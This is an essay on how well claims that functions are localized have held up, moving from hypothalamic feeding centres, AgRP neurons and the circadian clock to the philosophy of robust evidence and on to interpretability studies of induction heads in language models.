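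Evidence from single neurons was similarly mixed. Rolls and colleagues recorded from 764 neurons in and around the lateral hypothalamus of monkeys, and 13.6% responded to the sight or taste of food. These neurons responded only when the monkey was hungry, and one that had stopped responding to a food after the monkey ate a lot of it could still respond to another. This makes them good candidates for a role in appetite, but they were scattered among neurons with other functions and extended beyond the hypothalamus, so Rolls concluded that nobody could isolate a single feeding centre.

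### What the medial lesions changed

Rats with lesions of the ventromedial nucleus gained weight for a while and then levelled off, though they should have gone on overeating if the nucleus were simply a satiety centre. According to a commentary from SSIB, a society for research on eating and drinking, when the physiologist Gordon Kennedy dieted such rats back to their old weight and then let them eat freely, they overate again. The lesions had apparently raised the amount of fat that the rats maintained. Neal Miller had also found that these rats lacked motivation, which is odd if they were overeating from excessive hunger.

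Once researchers could measure insulin in blood, they found that lesions of the medial hypothalamus raise insulin levels, which makes the body store more fat. Destroying the cells that secrete insulin stopped the overeating, but it also made the rats diabetic. In another experiment, lesions still caused obesity in diabetic rats whose insulin came only from injections. Extra insulin therefore seems to explain only some of the obesity.

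The medial region does help restrain eating. Moran cites experiments in which mice overate and became obese after one type of ventromedial neuron lost its receptors for leptin, a hormone made by fat cells. This part of the two-centre account has lasted best, though the evidence concerns one cell type's response to a hormone, not a general switch for satiety.

### AgRP neurons

The neurons that now look most like a source of hunger are in the arcuate nucleus, near the midline at the base of the hypothalamus. They make agouti-related peptide (AgRP), a molecule that promotes eating. POMC neurons, which reduce eating, are mixed in with them. A lesion or an electrode there affects both kinds, so the older methods could hardly have separated them.

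In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), Aponte and colleagues gave mouse AgRP neurons a light-sensitive channel so that light would activate only these neurons. Activating just 800 of them made the mice eat voraciously within minutes. Activating more neurons, or stimulating them faster, increased the effect. The mice ate rather than drank, even the first time they were stimulated. Other researchers showed that inhibiting these neurons made hungry mice eat less.

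The effects of stimulation still depend on circumstances. *The Role of Glial Cells in Regulating Feeding Behavior* notes that activating AgRP neurons when no food is present increases repetitive, compulsive behaviour. Targeting one cell type also does not guarantee a specific function. In *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode and Potentiate Sucrose's Palatability*, researchers used light to activate one type of neuron in the lateral hypothalamus, and the mice licked an empty spout if it was the nearest object. Some gnawed cork when only cork was available. These results are much like what Valenstein's group had seen, but without the complication of passing fibres.

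AgRP neurons don't act as a simple command to eat either. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen and colleagues found that the neurons normally fall quiet before a meal begins, but their earlier activity can keep driving a mouse to eat. On Stellar's theory, eating should rise and fall with activity in the hunger centre, but here most of the eating comes after that activity has dropped.

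Researchers still dispute whether mice need AgRP neurons. In 2005 several laboratories reported that destroying them in adult mice caused severe loss of appetite and could lead to starvation. Destroying them in newborns had little effect, presumably because the developing brain compensated. More recently, mice that lost nearly all of them as adults kept a normal weight and ate normally except after a fast, when they ate less than usual. In 2025 researchers silenced the neurons in obese mice that lacked leptin. Blood sugar returned to normal for ten weeks, but the mice ate as much as before. *The mitigation of activity-based anorexia by obese adipose tissue transplant*, published in 2026, nevertheless states that destroying the neurons in adults is fatal. The safest reading is that AgRP neurons strongly increase eating when the body is short of food, while other cells can sustain ordinary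 meals.

Several other groups of cells promote eating. *Identification of AgRP cells in the murine hindbrain that drive feeding* describes one far from the arcuate nucleus. *Ventral pallidal GABAergic neurons control hedonic feeding and obesity* (2026) compares AgRP neurons with cells in the ventral pallidum. Activating either made mice eat a rich, fatty diet, but activating the pallidal cells made only 3 of 12 mice eat ordinary chow. Stimulating AgRP neurons for half an hour before food arrived also increased later eating, while stimulating the pallidal cells beforehand did not. The pallidal cells seem to promote eating for pleasure more than eating from hunger.

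Recent work also connects AgRP neurons to the dopamine system that had confounded the early lesion studies. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, found that AgRP neurons affect dopamine release indirectly, by reducing the inhibition of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. This increases the dopamine response to food. AgRP neurons also weaken the response to other rewards. Hungry mice needed the dopamine signal when they encountered food in order to go on and eat it. Dopamine is therefore part of how hunger leads to eating, in addition to its general role in movement.

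The discovery of AgRP neurons did more to replace the old idea of a lateral feeding centre than to confirm it. These neurons lie in the medial hypothalamus, the side that Stellar assigned to satiety, and researchers identified them by the molecules they make, not by subdividing the lateral area. The lateral area still has a role in eating. When Urstadt and Berridge used light to stimulate neurons there, rats ate most readily if the light reached the middle portion, roughly where Anand and Brobeck had placed their lesions. But that stimulation was also rewarding, and lateral neurons can make an animal lick a dry spout, so "feeding centre" describes their function poorly.

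## What separated the claims that lasted from those that did not

In 1954 the evidence for a feeding centre in the brain was in some respects better than the evidence in 1972 that the suprachiasmatic nucleus (SCN) was the brain's daily clock. The evidence for the feeding centre came from lesions, controls in neighbouring areas and electrical stimulation, while the evidence for the SCN at first consisted of little more than two short papers on lesions. Yet the clock, unlike the feeding centre, has kept its site and a recognizable function. A useful marker of lasting claims should help explain this difference.

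### Six cases and six markers

Six kinds of evidence could plausibly explain why some claims lasted and others did not. "Gap" means that a claim's main supporters did not rely on that kind of evidence in the years shown.

| Marker | Motor cortex, 1870–81 | Insulin from the pancreas, 1889–1925 | Enzymes as proteins, 1926–39 | One gene, one enzyme, 1941–58 | Daily clock in the SCN, 1972–90 | Lateral feeding centre, 1951–54 |
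|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow phenomenon, measured beforehand | Partly: muscle twitches, which the experiment itself produced | Yes: sugar in urine and blood | Yes: breakdown of urea | Yes: production of a known nutrient | Yes: free-running period | Partly: food eaten, which depends on more than hunger |
| Ablation and stimulation agree | Partly: dogs could still walk after removals | Gap: ablation only | Gap | Gap: mutations only disable | Gap: ablation only | Yes |
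| Neighbour controls | Yes: the back of the cortex gave no movement | Yes: digestive tissue yielded little or no insulin | Gap | Yes: other genes affected other reactions | Yes: a cut in front of the nucleus spared the rhythm | Yes: nearby lesions did less |
| Rescue or transfer | Gap | Yes: grafts, then extracts | Partly: heat-damaged trypsin recovered along with its protein | Gap: nutrients bypassed the fault | Yes: hosts took on the donor's period | Gap |
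| Part identified independently of its function | Gap: the current located it | Yes: anatomists already knew it | Yes: crystal shape and solubility | Partly: crosses traced one gene, but by following the fault | Yes: known anatomy and a nerve path from the eye | Partly: a known region, but the lesions picked the spot |
| Methods with different errors agree | Partly: currents and epilepsy agreed, removals less so | Yes: removals, grafts, extracts | Yes: heat, radiation, digestion | Late: enzyme measurements in the 1950s | Yes: lesions, recordings, grafts | No: lesions and currents both affect passing fibres |

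Agreement between ablation and stimulation is a poor marker of which claims lasted. Only the feeding centre claim clearly had such agreement, and it was misleading because both methods affect fibres passing through the site. Controls at neighbouring sites don't separate the lasting claims from the others either, because a bundle of fibres can be confined to as small an area as a group of cells.

The choice of what to measure seems to have mattered more. A weak or clumsy animal eats less even if its hunger is unchanged. It may also run less on a wheel, but there is no reason for weakness or clumsiness to shorten its daily cycle to 20 hours.

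Rescue and independent identification do not explain why the motor cortex claim lasted, since it had neither in 1881. On a simple count of the table, it did no better than the feeding centre claim. But Putnam had directly tested the best alternative explanation, critics' suggestion that the current was reaching deeper structures, by cutting under the cortex.

The other claims that lasted had also been tested against an alternative explanation. Hédon's grafts tested whether diabetes came from damaged nerves, and Northrop tried repeatedly to separate pepsin's activity from its protein. If the SCN were only a relay, hamsters given a transplanted one should have returned to their old period. Horowitz and Leupold's answer to Delbrück was less complete, but most of their mutants could have produced evidence against their claim. For the feeding centre, the obvious alternative was that the lesions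 had cut fibres passing through it. Anand and Brobeck knew this, but they argued against it when they could have tested it by cutting the fibres somewhere else.

This pattern may be more useful than any single row of the table. It is partly circular, since a claim that fails such a test usually doesn't survive. But even without knowing whether a claim will survive, a reader can check whether anyone has run the test.

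### Methods with different errors

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent means of detecting it agree. His argument borrows from the engineering of reliable machines. If an inference has m steps, each with an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance that every step is right is (1 − p)ᵐ. For example, the inference to a feeding centre required that the lesions had hit the intended spot, that the rats had lost their hunger and not some other ability, and that local cells were responsible. If each of these had a 90% chance of being right, all three would be right only 73% of the time. By contrast, m independent lines of evidence for the same conclusion mislead completely only if all of them fail, and if each has a chance p of failing, the chance of that is pᵐ.

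Suppose that two methods each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. Now suppose that half of each method's error comes from a fault they share, such as an effect on passing fibres. The shared fault makes both wrong together in 10% of cases. In the remaining 90%, each method goes wrong by itself one time in nine, which keeps its overall error at 20%. The proportion of cases in which both are wrong is then

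0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11

or about 11%, nearly three times the figure for independent methods. Adding a third method with the same fault lowers it only to 10.1%, and no number of further ones can bring it below 10%. A third method that is equally unreliable but has entirely separate errors lowers it to 2.2%. For the feeding centre, one experiment with a poison that spared the fibres was therefore worth more than any number of extra lesions and electrodes.

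Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, express the benefit of agreement between methods as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the example, each method gives a "yes" 80% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so one yes has a ratio of 4. The ratios multiply for independent methods, so two yeses have a ratio of 16. With the shared fault, two yeses have a ratio of only 6.4.

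Stegenga and Menon also argue that using different materials or theories doesn't guarantee this benefit. Under their stricter condition, if someone already knew whether the hypothesis was true, learning the result of one method wouldn't help them predict the result of the other.

Agreement between seemingly varied methods means little if the methods are not independent enough. This was the problem with the mesosome, a structure that cell biologists thought they had discovered inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. Fitz-James saw mesosomes with both light and electron microscopes after preserving the cells in several ways, and he also reported seeing them in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists purified them from several species, and work on their function continued into the 1970s. Most scientists now think that mesosomes are artefacts, partly because new ways of preserving the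 cells gave different results.

### When methods disagree

Reasonably good methods should disagree quite often. In the example above, two independent methods give different answers in 32% of cases, while two methods with a shared fault do so in only 18%. Unusually frequent agreement may therefore indicate a shared error.

Stegenga (2009) argues in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that most real evidence is discordant, and that appeals to robustness give no guidance when it is. Results may contradict one another, or they may be hard to compare because one comes from mice and another from a mathematical model.

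Stegenga's example is how influenza spreads. Many clinicians believed that people catch it through close contact, because outbreaks rarely spread over long distances and nurses seldom caught it without giving close care. Other researchers thought it could travel through the air, based on mathematical models, some animal experiments and an outbreak aboard a grounded aeroplane. Health authorities had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones, and had no principled way to combine such different evidence. Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" in these situations, because having several kinds of evidence created the problem.

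*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies that robustness is still an important aim of research. In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin recommends withholding judgement when methods disagree. His calculations favour this over guessing, at least for a scientist who doesn't know which method to trust.

The evidence for the surviving localizations often conflicted, and their history suggests a more active response than counting results for and against. Goltz's dog walked after losing much of its cortex, while Ferrier's monkey was paralysed. Pancreas grafts prevented diabetes, but extracts kept failing to treat it. A physiologist who counted successful and unsuccessful treatments in 1910 might well have stopped attributing diabetes to the pancreas.

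Researchers made progress by working out why one method had failed. For example, dogs depend less on the motor cortex than monkeys do, and a bad extract is weak evidence about the gland it came from. Wimsatt's procedure includes this step, since he tells investigators to analyse and explain any failure of their methods to agree. Stegenga is right that no formula can do this for them. But an explanation can gain support when a prediction drawn from it succeeds, as when Collip's purer extract worked in the same patient who had hardly responded to the cruder one. Without such a test, explaining away disagreement is dangerous. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argues that believers in the mesosome did this by blaming conflicting results on differences in experimental set-up.

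### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Good evidence about a site can still support a false claim about its function. This is hard to demonstrate in a brain because nobody knows the site's true function. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied neuroscience methods to a computer chip that engineers understand completely.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" examined the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. A nearly identical version ran Atari's early video games. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games.

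Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the simulated chip could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Transistors perform small operations, such as part of an addition, and none is specific to a game. Someone applying the usual reasoning from lesions might still wrongly conclude that a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong is the Donkey Kong transistor.

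The false claim would pass several of the tests in the table. The lesion is perfectly precise, disabling other transistors has different effects, and repairing the damaged transistor would restore the game. Anyone can also identify the transistor in a photograph without knowing what it does.

Replacing the transistor with one copied from elsewhere on the chip would expose the mistake. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, so any copy should restore Donkey Kong equally well. A transplanted SCN, by contrast, gives the recipient the donor's circadian period.

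Jonas and Kording attribute much of the problem to the behaviour they had to measure, because starting a game involves many of the processor's operations at once. They think lesions could have been more informative if the chip had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step. Breaking down urea is much closer to a single operation than eating is, since a rat has to notice food, approach it, pick it up and swallow it. In that respect, eating is more like starting a game than like an addition.

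The analogy has limits because Jonas and Kording removed single transistors, while most of the classic lesions removed whole regions. They accept that disabling something larger, such as the separate graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they don't think that knowing where a function is located is the same as understanding it. Brains can also reorganize after damage, which this chip cannot, but that makes lesions in animals harder to interpret.

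### How the surviving claims changed

For most of the claims that lasted, the part identified is no longer thought to be the only one that does the job. Other parts can also produce movements, catalyse the same reaction or keep time, and genes and enzymes do not match one to one. The islets of the pancreas come closest to an exception, since Macleod's view that they are the body's only effective source of insulin still stands.

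Researchers also narrowed the functions they assigned to several structures. They now credit the motor cortex mainly with refining movements, and the SCN with timing daily activity but not every organ's clock. In other cases they traced the function to a smaller part of the original structure, as when physiologists traced insulin production to the islets of the pancreas.

The claim that the lateral hypothalamus contains the feeding centre changed in a different way, because AgRP neurons, the best current candidates for a source of hunger, lie outside that area.

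These changes suggest that a new claim's site deserves more trust than its description of the function, and that its claim to exclusivity deserves the least. This order partly follows from the definition of survival, because a claim that lost its site would not count as a survivor. But the definition did not require claims to lose their exclusivity, and almost all of them did.

### Easier systems, coarser claims and hindsight

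The claims that lasted may have done so because their systems were easier to study, regardless of how good the evidence was. Wimsatt remarks that natural scientists have been fortunate to have many systems they can isolate and localize, which lets them ignore context. For example, an enzyme works in a test tube, and a gland can work almost anywhere with a blood supply. *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* points out that localization gives systematically wrong answers when its assumptions about a system are false, so it could succeed in biochemistry and still fail in the study of thought.

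Easier systems explain part of the pattern, because they also allow better tests. For example, nobody could test Ferrier's claim by grafting a working motor cortex into his monkey. But this explains less well the difference between the SCN and the feeding centre, since both are in the hypothalamus and researchers first studied them with similar lesions. A rhythm with a fixed period was easier to interpret than feeding, so the ease came at least partly from the choice of phenomenon. The motor cortex is also not an easy system, yet its localization has lasted the longest.

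Coarse claims also have an advantage, because "the front of the cortex has something to do with movement" is much harder to refute than a claim about one muscle and one point. If Stellar had said only that some part of the hypothalamus produces hunger, the discovery of AgRP neurons would have counted as a success for him. The claim that there is a motor cortex has probably lasted partly for this reason, since people still dispute whether points in it represent muscles, movements or actions.

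However, several of the lasting claims were precise, so coarseness cannot explain why they held up. Sumner identified a particular protein and measured how fast it broke down urea. The hamster transplants could have contradicted the claim they tested by producing a rhythm with a 24-hour period instead of the donor's 20-hour period.

Hindsight is the most serious problem with this comparison, which includes five successes and one failure, all famous and with outcomes already known. Stegenga warns that agreement among methods is easier to see in retrospect, when historians reconstruct the route to a success and leave out the false starts.

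Even useless markers would often seem to predict survival in a sample this small. Suppose that six markers have no connection with survival and that each is missing from just one of the six cases, chosen independently at random. Each marker has a one in six chance of being missing from the case that failed, so the chance that at least one of them is missing only from that case is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or 67%.

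The dates in the table add a further problem, because they allow 18 years of evidence for the SCN and only three for the feeding centre. In 1972 the SCN claim had no support from transplants or recordings from isolated tissue, so it would have been hard to rank it above the feeding centre claim of 1954. Some of the markers may therefore show only that people have had time to test a claim well. Publication can add to the impression of agreement, because reviewers often hold back a paper until it includes a second, matching line of evidence, as Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) note in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*.

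A fairer test would start with every localization claim in, for example, a 1950 physiology textbook. One group of readers would score the evidence published by then without knowing what happened next, and another would judge which claims survived. Failures matter because a study confined to successes would miss cases like the mesosome, which several methods appeared to support.

### Functions that depend on context

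Some philosophers doubt that better evidence would help, because they think many biological systems don't divide into parts with their own functions. Silberstein and Chemero argue that most complex biological systems depend on context and on constraints from the whole in ways that violate localization. They deny that this is only an effect of describing such systems as networks.

How fast a disease spreads can depend on the overall pattern of contacts among people, which studying each person separately would miss. Nobody has found the site of the clock that lets animals anticipate meals, and it may likewise depend on the overall pattern of interactions among its parts.

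Burnston replies that such arguments defeat only atomism, the assumption that researchers can say what a part does with little reference to the rest of the system and that explanations run only from parts to whole. Under contextualism, Burnston's alternative, a part's function can change with its surroundings and interactions, but researchers can still assign it a function within a given context.

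A common example is area MT, a region of the visual cortex whose neurons respond both to the speed and direction of a moving object and to its depth. Their activity can signal either one, depending on what the animal is looking at. Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, distinguishes what a part is able to do from what it is doing at the moment. MT can keep the ability to signal both motion and depth even if it signals only depth when nothing in view is moving. Barack allows that some changes, such as a change in the network a part belongs to, can also alter its abilities.

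This distinction applies well to enzymes. The tobacco plants showed that a claim about Rubisco's control over photosynthesis must specify the context, even though a claim about the reaction it catalyzes can hold in every context.

Bechtel uses small-world networks to give a reason to expect specialized parts even in a heavily connected brain. In these networks, many of a unit's neighbours are connected to each other (high clustering), and a signal needs few steps on average to get from one unit to another (short paths). A regular grid has high clustering but long paths, while a randomly connected network has short paths but low clustering. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz found that randomly rerouting a small share of a grid's connections greatly shortens its paths while clustering stays high.

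Studies of the connections in cat and macaque cortex have found local clusters joined by longer connections. Bechtel argues that the clusters can specialize, while the longer connections let activity elsewhere adjust what the clusters do. Neurons in the thalamus, deep in the brain, relay information to and from the cortex when they fire about 10 times a second. At about 6 times a second, they draw cortical neurons into slower rhythms, including some typical of early sleep. Processing in area MT changes with these rhythms, but MT still contributes to detecting motion. For Bechtel, localizing a function is a first approximation, and researchers then have to find out how the rest of the system modifies it.

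His reply fits the lasting claims well, since researchers revised nearly all of them in this way. But the feeding centre was also a first approximation, and calling it one does not make the claim correct. Contextualism carries a similar risk, because a defender could say that Valenstein's electrodes had reached a feeding centre when food was present and a drinking centre when there was only water. Barack notes that functions defined this narrowly don't generalize even to similar situations. To be testable, a claim about context has to specify the relevant conditions in advance and predict what the part will do in a condition nobody has tried.

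## Induction heads in language models

Researchers can examine a trained neural network more thoroughly than they can examine any animal, because they can record every part at once, remove any part, and rerun the same input as often as they like. But the network's parts develop through training, unlike those of the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, which engineers designed, so researchers still have to work out what each part does. One of the best-known attempts concerns induction heads, small components of language models that help continue repeated sequences.

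### Tokens, layers and heads

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of network that predicts how a text continues. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in every list. The model then converts the last token's list into a probability for each possible next token. Training improves these predictions by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what each layer adds.

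Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. To update position i, a head gives a score sᵢⱼ to every position j up to and including i, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The head then adds information from those positions to position i, in proportion to the weights. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. The other component, the feed-forward or multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, transforms the list at each position separately.

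Attention heads in a language model are easy to ablate. An experimenter can replace a head's output with zeros or with its average over many other texts. Using the average is less likely to disrupt later layers simply by giving them unusual input.

Activation patching is more like a transplant. Suppose a model reads "plum chair rope plum chair" and predicts "rope". The experimenter then runs the model on "frog lamp tin plum chair", where nothing suggests "rope". During this second run, she replaces one head's output at the last "chair" with its output from the first run. If the probability of "rope" jumps, that output carried information favouring "rope". Unlike ablation, patching can show which answer a part supplies.

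### Continuing a repeated sequence

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains induction heads with the sequence ABCAB, which a model should continue with C. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and records which token was there.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
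| Mark: the token before it | None | A | B | C | A |

The later one is the induction head. At the final B, it gives a high score to any position marked with B. Only the third position, which holds C, has that mark, so the head attends to it and raises the probability that C is the next token. If the third position scores 4 and the other four score 0, C receives e⁴/(e⁴ + 4), or 93%, of the head's attention. The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens usually go together, so it also works on sequences that never occurred in training.

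With a score of 1 instead of 4, C would receive only 40% of the attention. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that such softer matching lets the two heads go beyond copying exact repeats and also use shorter matches and overall token frequencies in the text, much as older statistical language models did.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one when it last appeared (prefix matching) and raise that token's probability (copying). In small models without MLP layers, they could also trace the mechanism in the parameters. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that a relatively simple structure in the parameters of two-layer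 models implements the mechanism.

### A jump during training

Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic thought induction heads might do much more than repeat sequences. Language models can use examples or other information in a prompt without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. The researchers measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

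"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the measure of in-context learning rose abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (A nat is a logarithmic unit of prediction error. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early in it.) Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which have no earlier layer to supply the information that induction heads need, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

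Induction heads form during training at the same time as in-context learning jumps, but the two may have a common cause. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let a single head use information about the token before each position. One-layer models then had the same jump, and deeper models had it sooner. When the researchers ablated heads in small models without MLP layers, they found that almost all the in-context learning depended on induction heads.

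"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reported no ablations for its largest models and relied on the timing of changes during training and a few examples. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model met the paper's definition of an induction head and also matched categories. The prompt labelled pairs of words by type, such as 0 for a month and an animal or 3 for a colour and a fruit. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier pairs of the same type.

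Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, if some of them match similar tokens as well as identical ones. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and rated it strong for small models without MLP layers but only medium for large ones. The main weakness, which they acknowledged, is that the jump in in-context learning during training might mark the moment when a model learns to combine heads across layers, which would make many other mechanisms possible at the same time.

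### Removing the heads from larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated attention heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix matching on random tokens, removed the top 1% or 3%, and compared this with removing random heads from the same layers. In one task, where guessing would be right half the time, the model saw ten labelled examples and had to label a new string of letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in XHXH, and "Bar" if it was random.

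| Accuracy on the repeated-pair task | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| 1% of heads removed at random | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% of induction heads removed | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| 3% of heads removed at random | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Top 1% kept, but matching blocked | 65.3% | 72.1% |

For the last row, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones. This hurt performance almost as much as removing the heads, which is good evidence that the heads contribute through matching. Results on ordinary language tasks were similar but less consistent. On a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1% of induction heads cut Llama's benefit from ten examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. Crosbie and Shutova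 acknowledge that such ablations cannot show whether other mechanisms also contribute.

Recent work supports the narrower claim about copying. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 500 words in random order, followed by a repeat of one of them. Several models favoured the word that had followed it in the list. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, the probability of that word fell from 4.3% with one induction head removed to 1.4% with 100 removed. Removing random heads usually raised the probability. Llama-3.1-8B hardly favoured the word even before any heads were removed, so its results provide little evidence for or against the claim.

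Comparing induction heads with other components, not just random heads, is also useful. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70m, removing the strongest induction head reduced a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP layer beside it reduced the score by 2.16. An MLP layer has far more parameters than one head, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it shows that copying depends on more than attention. Induction heads are also not always indispensable. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance level at predicting artificial sequences, but a 3-billion-parameter model still did better than chance.

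### Function vector heads

A few-shot prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Some heads seem to produce a compact code for the task, called a function vector. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

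Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the 2% of heads that scored highest on each measure. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. But heads in each group typically scored higher than 90 to 95% of all heads on the other group's measure. Removing many induction heads may therefore damage function vectors too.

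Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function vector heads by removing each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. This suggests that some of the effect attributed to induction heads in earlier ablations, including those of Crosbie and Shutova, may have come from function vector heads.

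Yin and Steinhardt got a different result with the 2022 measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. Induction heads mattered more than function vector heads on this measure in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models got larger. Part of the disagreement arose because the two sides were discussing different abilities.

Differences between the tasks may also explain some of the disagreement. In the Foo and Bar tasks, the correct label always appears in the prompt, so a model can find and copy it. Many of the tasks that Yin and Steinhardt used require a word that may not appear in the prompt.

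Function vectors also pass a transfer test. Yin and Steinhardt added the heads' summed output for a task to prompts with shuffled answers, and most models regained most of their accuracy. They used output from random heads as the control. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses a version of the test that takes the output from a single prompt and adds it to a prompt with no examples.

Induction heads may still help function vector heads to form. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction.

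### Training a model to copy less

If other kinds of in-context learning grow out of induction heads, a model that barely develops these heads should learn poorly from examples. To test this, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model with no training signal from the tokens it could have predicted by copying, which made up 31.7% of the total. By the end of training, it was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Excluding the same number of tokens at random barely affected copying, at least in the first 5,000 steps.

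The model still did almost as well as the ordinary model on 34 few-shot tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying one, such as naming a country's capital, with an average accuracy of 19.5% against 20.6%. When the researchers excluded examples that happened to share the correct answer, it did better than the ordinary model, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Part of the ordinary model's score had apparently come from copying labels.

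These accuracies are low, the main comparison uses one training run of each kind, and the method reduced copying without eliminating it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that induction heads are irrelevant, but it makes it unlikely that few-shot learning can begin only after a sudden, strong burst of them.

Şahin and colleagues also found that the 50th-to-500th-token measure mainly reflects copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) changed the training data to encourage or suppress induction heads and found that the measure rose or fell with them. This result is therefore good causal evidence that induction heads affect the prediction of later tokens, but little evidence about whether they help a model answer a new question from examples.

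### Matching words and categories

A head can use much the same procedure to match something more abstract than a token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of whole words. In Llama-2-7b, removing token heads ruined the model's ability to copy nonsense but not its ability to translate or produce synonyms, while removing concept heads did the reverse. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy.

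Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". When they patched function vector heads instead, the output language changed and the meaning stayed the same. Like hamsters that took on their donor's circadian period, the model took on a specific property of the source, which depended on the heads patched. This is stronger evidence of localization than a fall in accuracy after ablation.

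*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters assign sentences to two classes with invented labels. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads mark each label with the class of the sentence before it. About ninety later "reader" heads attend from the new sentence to the labels whose mark matches its class. The readers are in effect induction heads that match a class instead of a token.

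Removing any single reader head in Qwen reduced the correct label's advantage by at most 0.09 nats, but removing twenty together reduced it by 0.74. Removing twenty random heads made almost no difference. Gao and Gao also patched in the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt in which one example sentence belonged to the other class. This reproduced about 60% of the effect of changing the sentence itself.

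In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the 16 heads with the highest standard induction scores, which are measured on repeated random tokens, increased the correct label's advantage by about one nat. Crosbie and Shutova had found the opposite in a larger Llama model with different tasks. These scores are therefore an unreliable guide to what a head does with examples.

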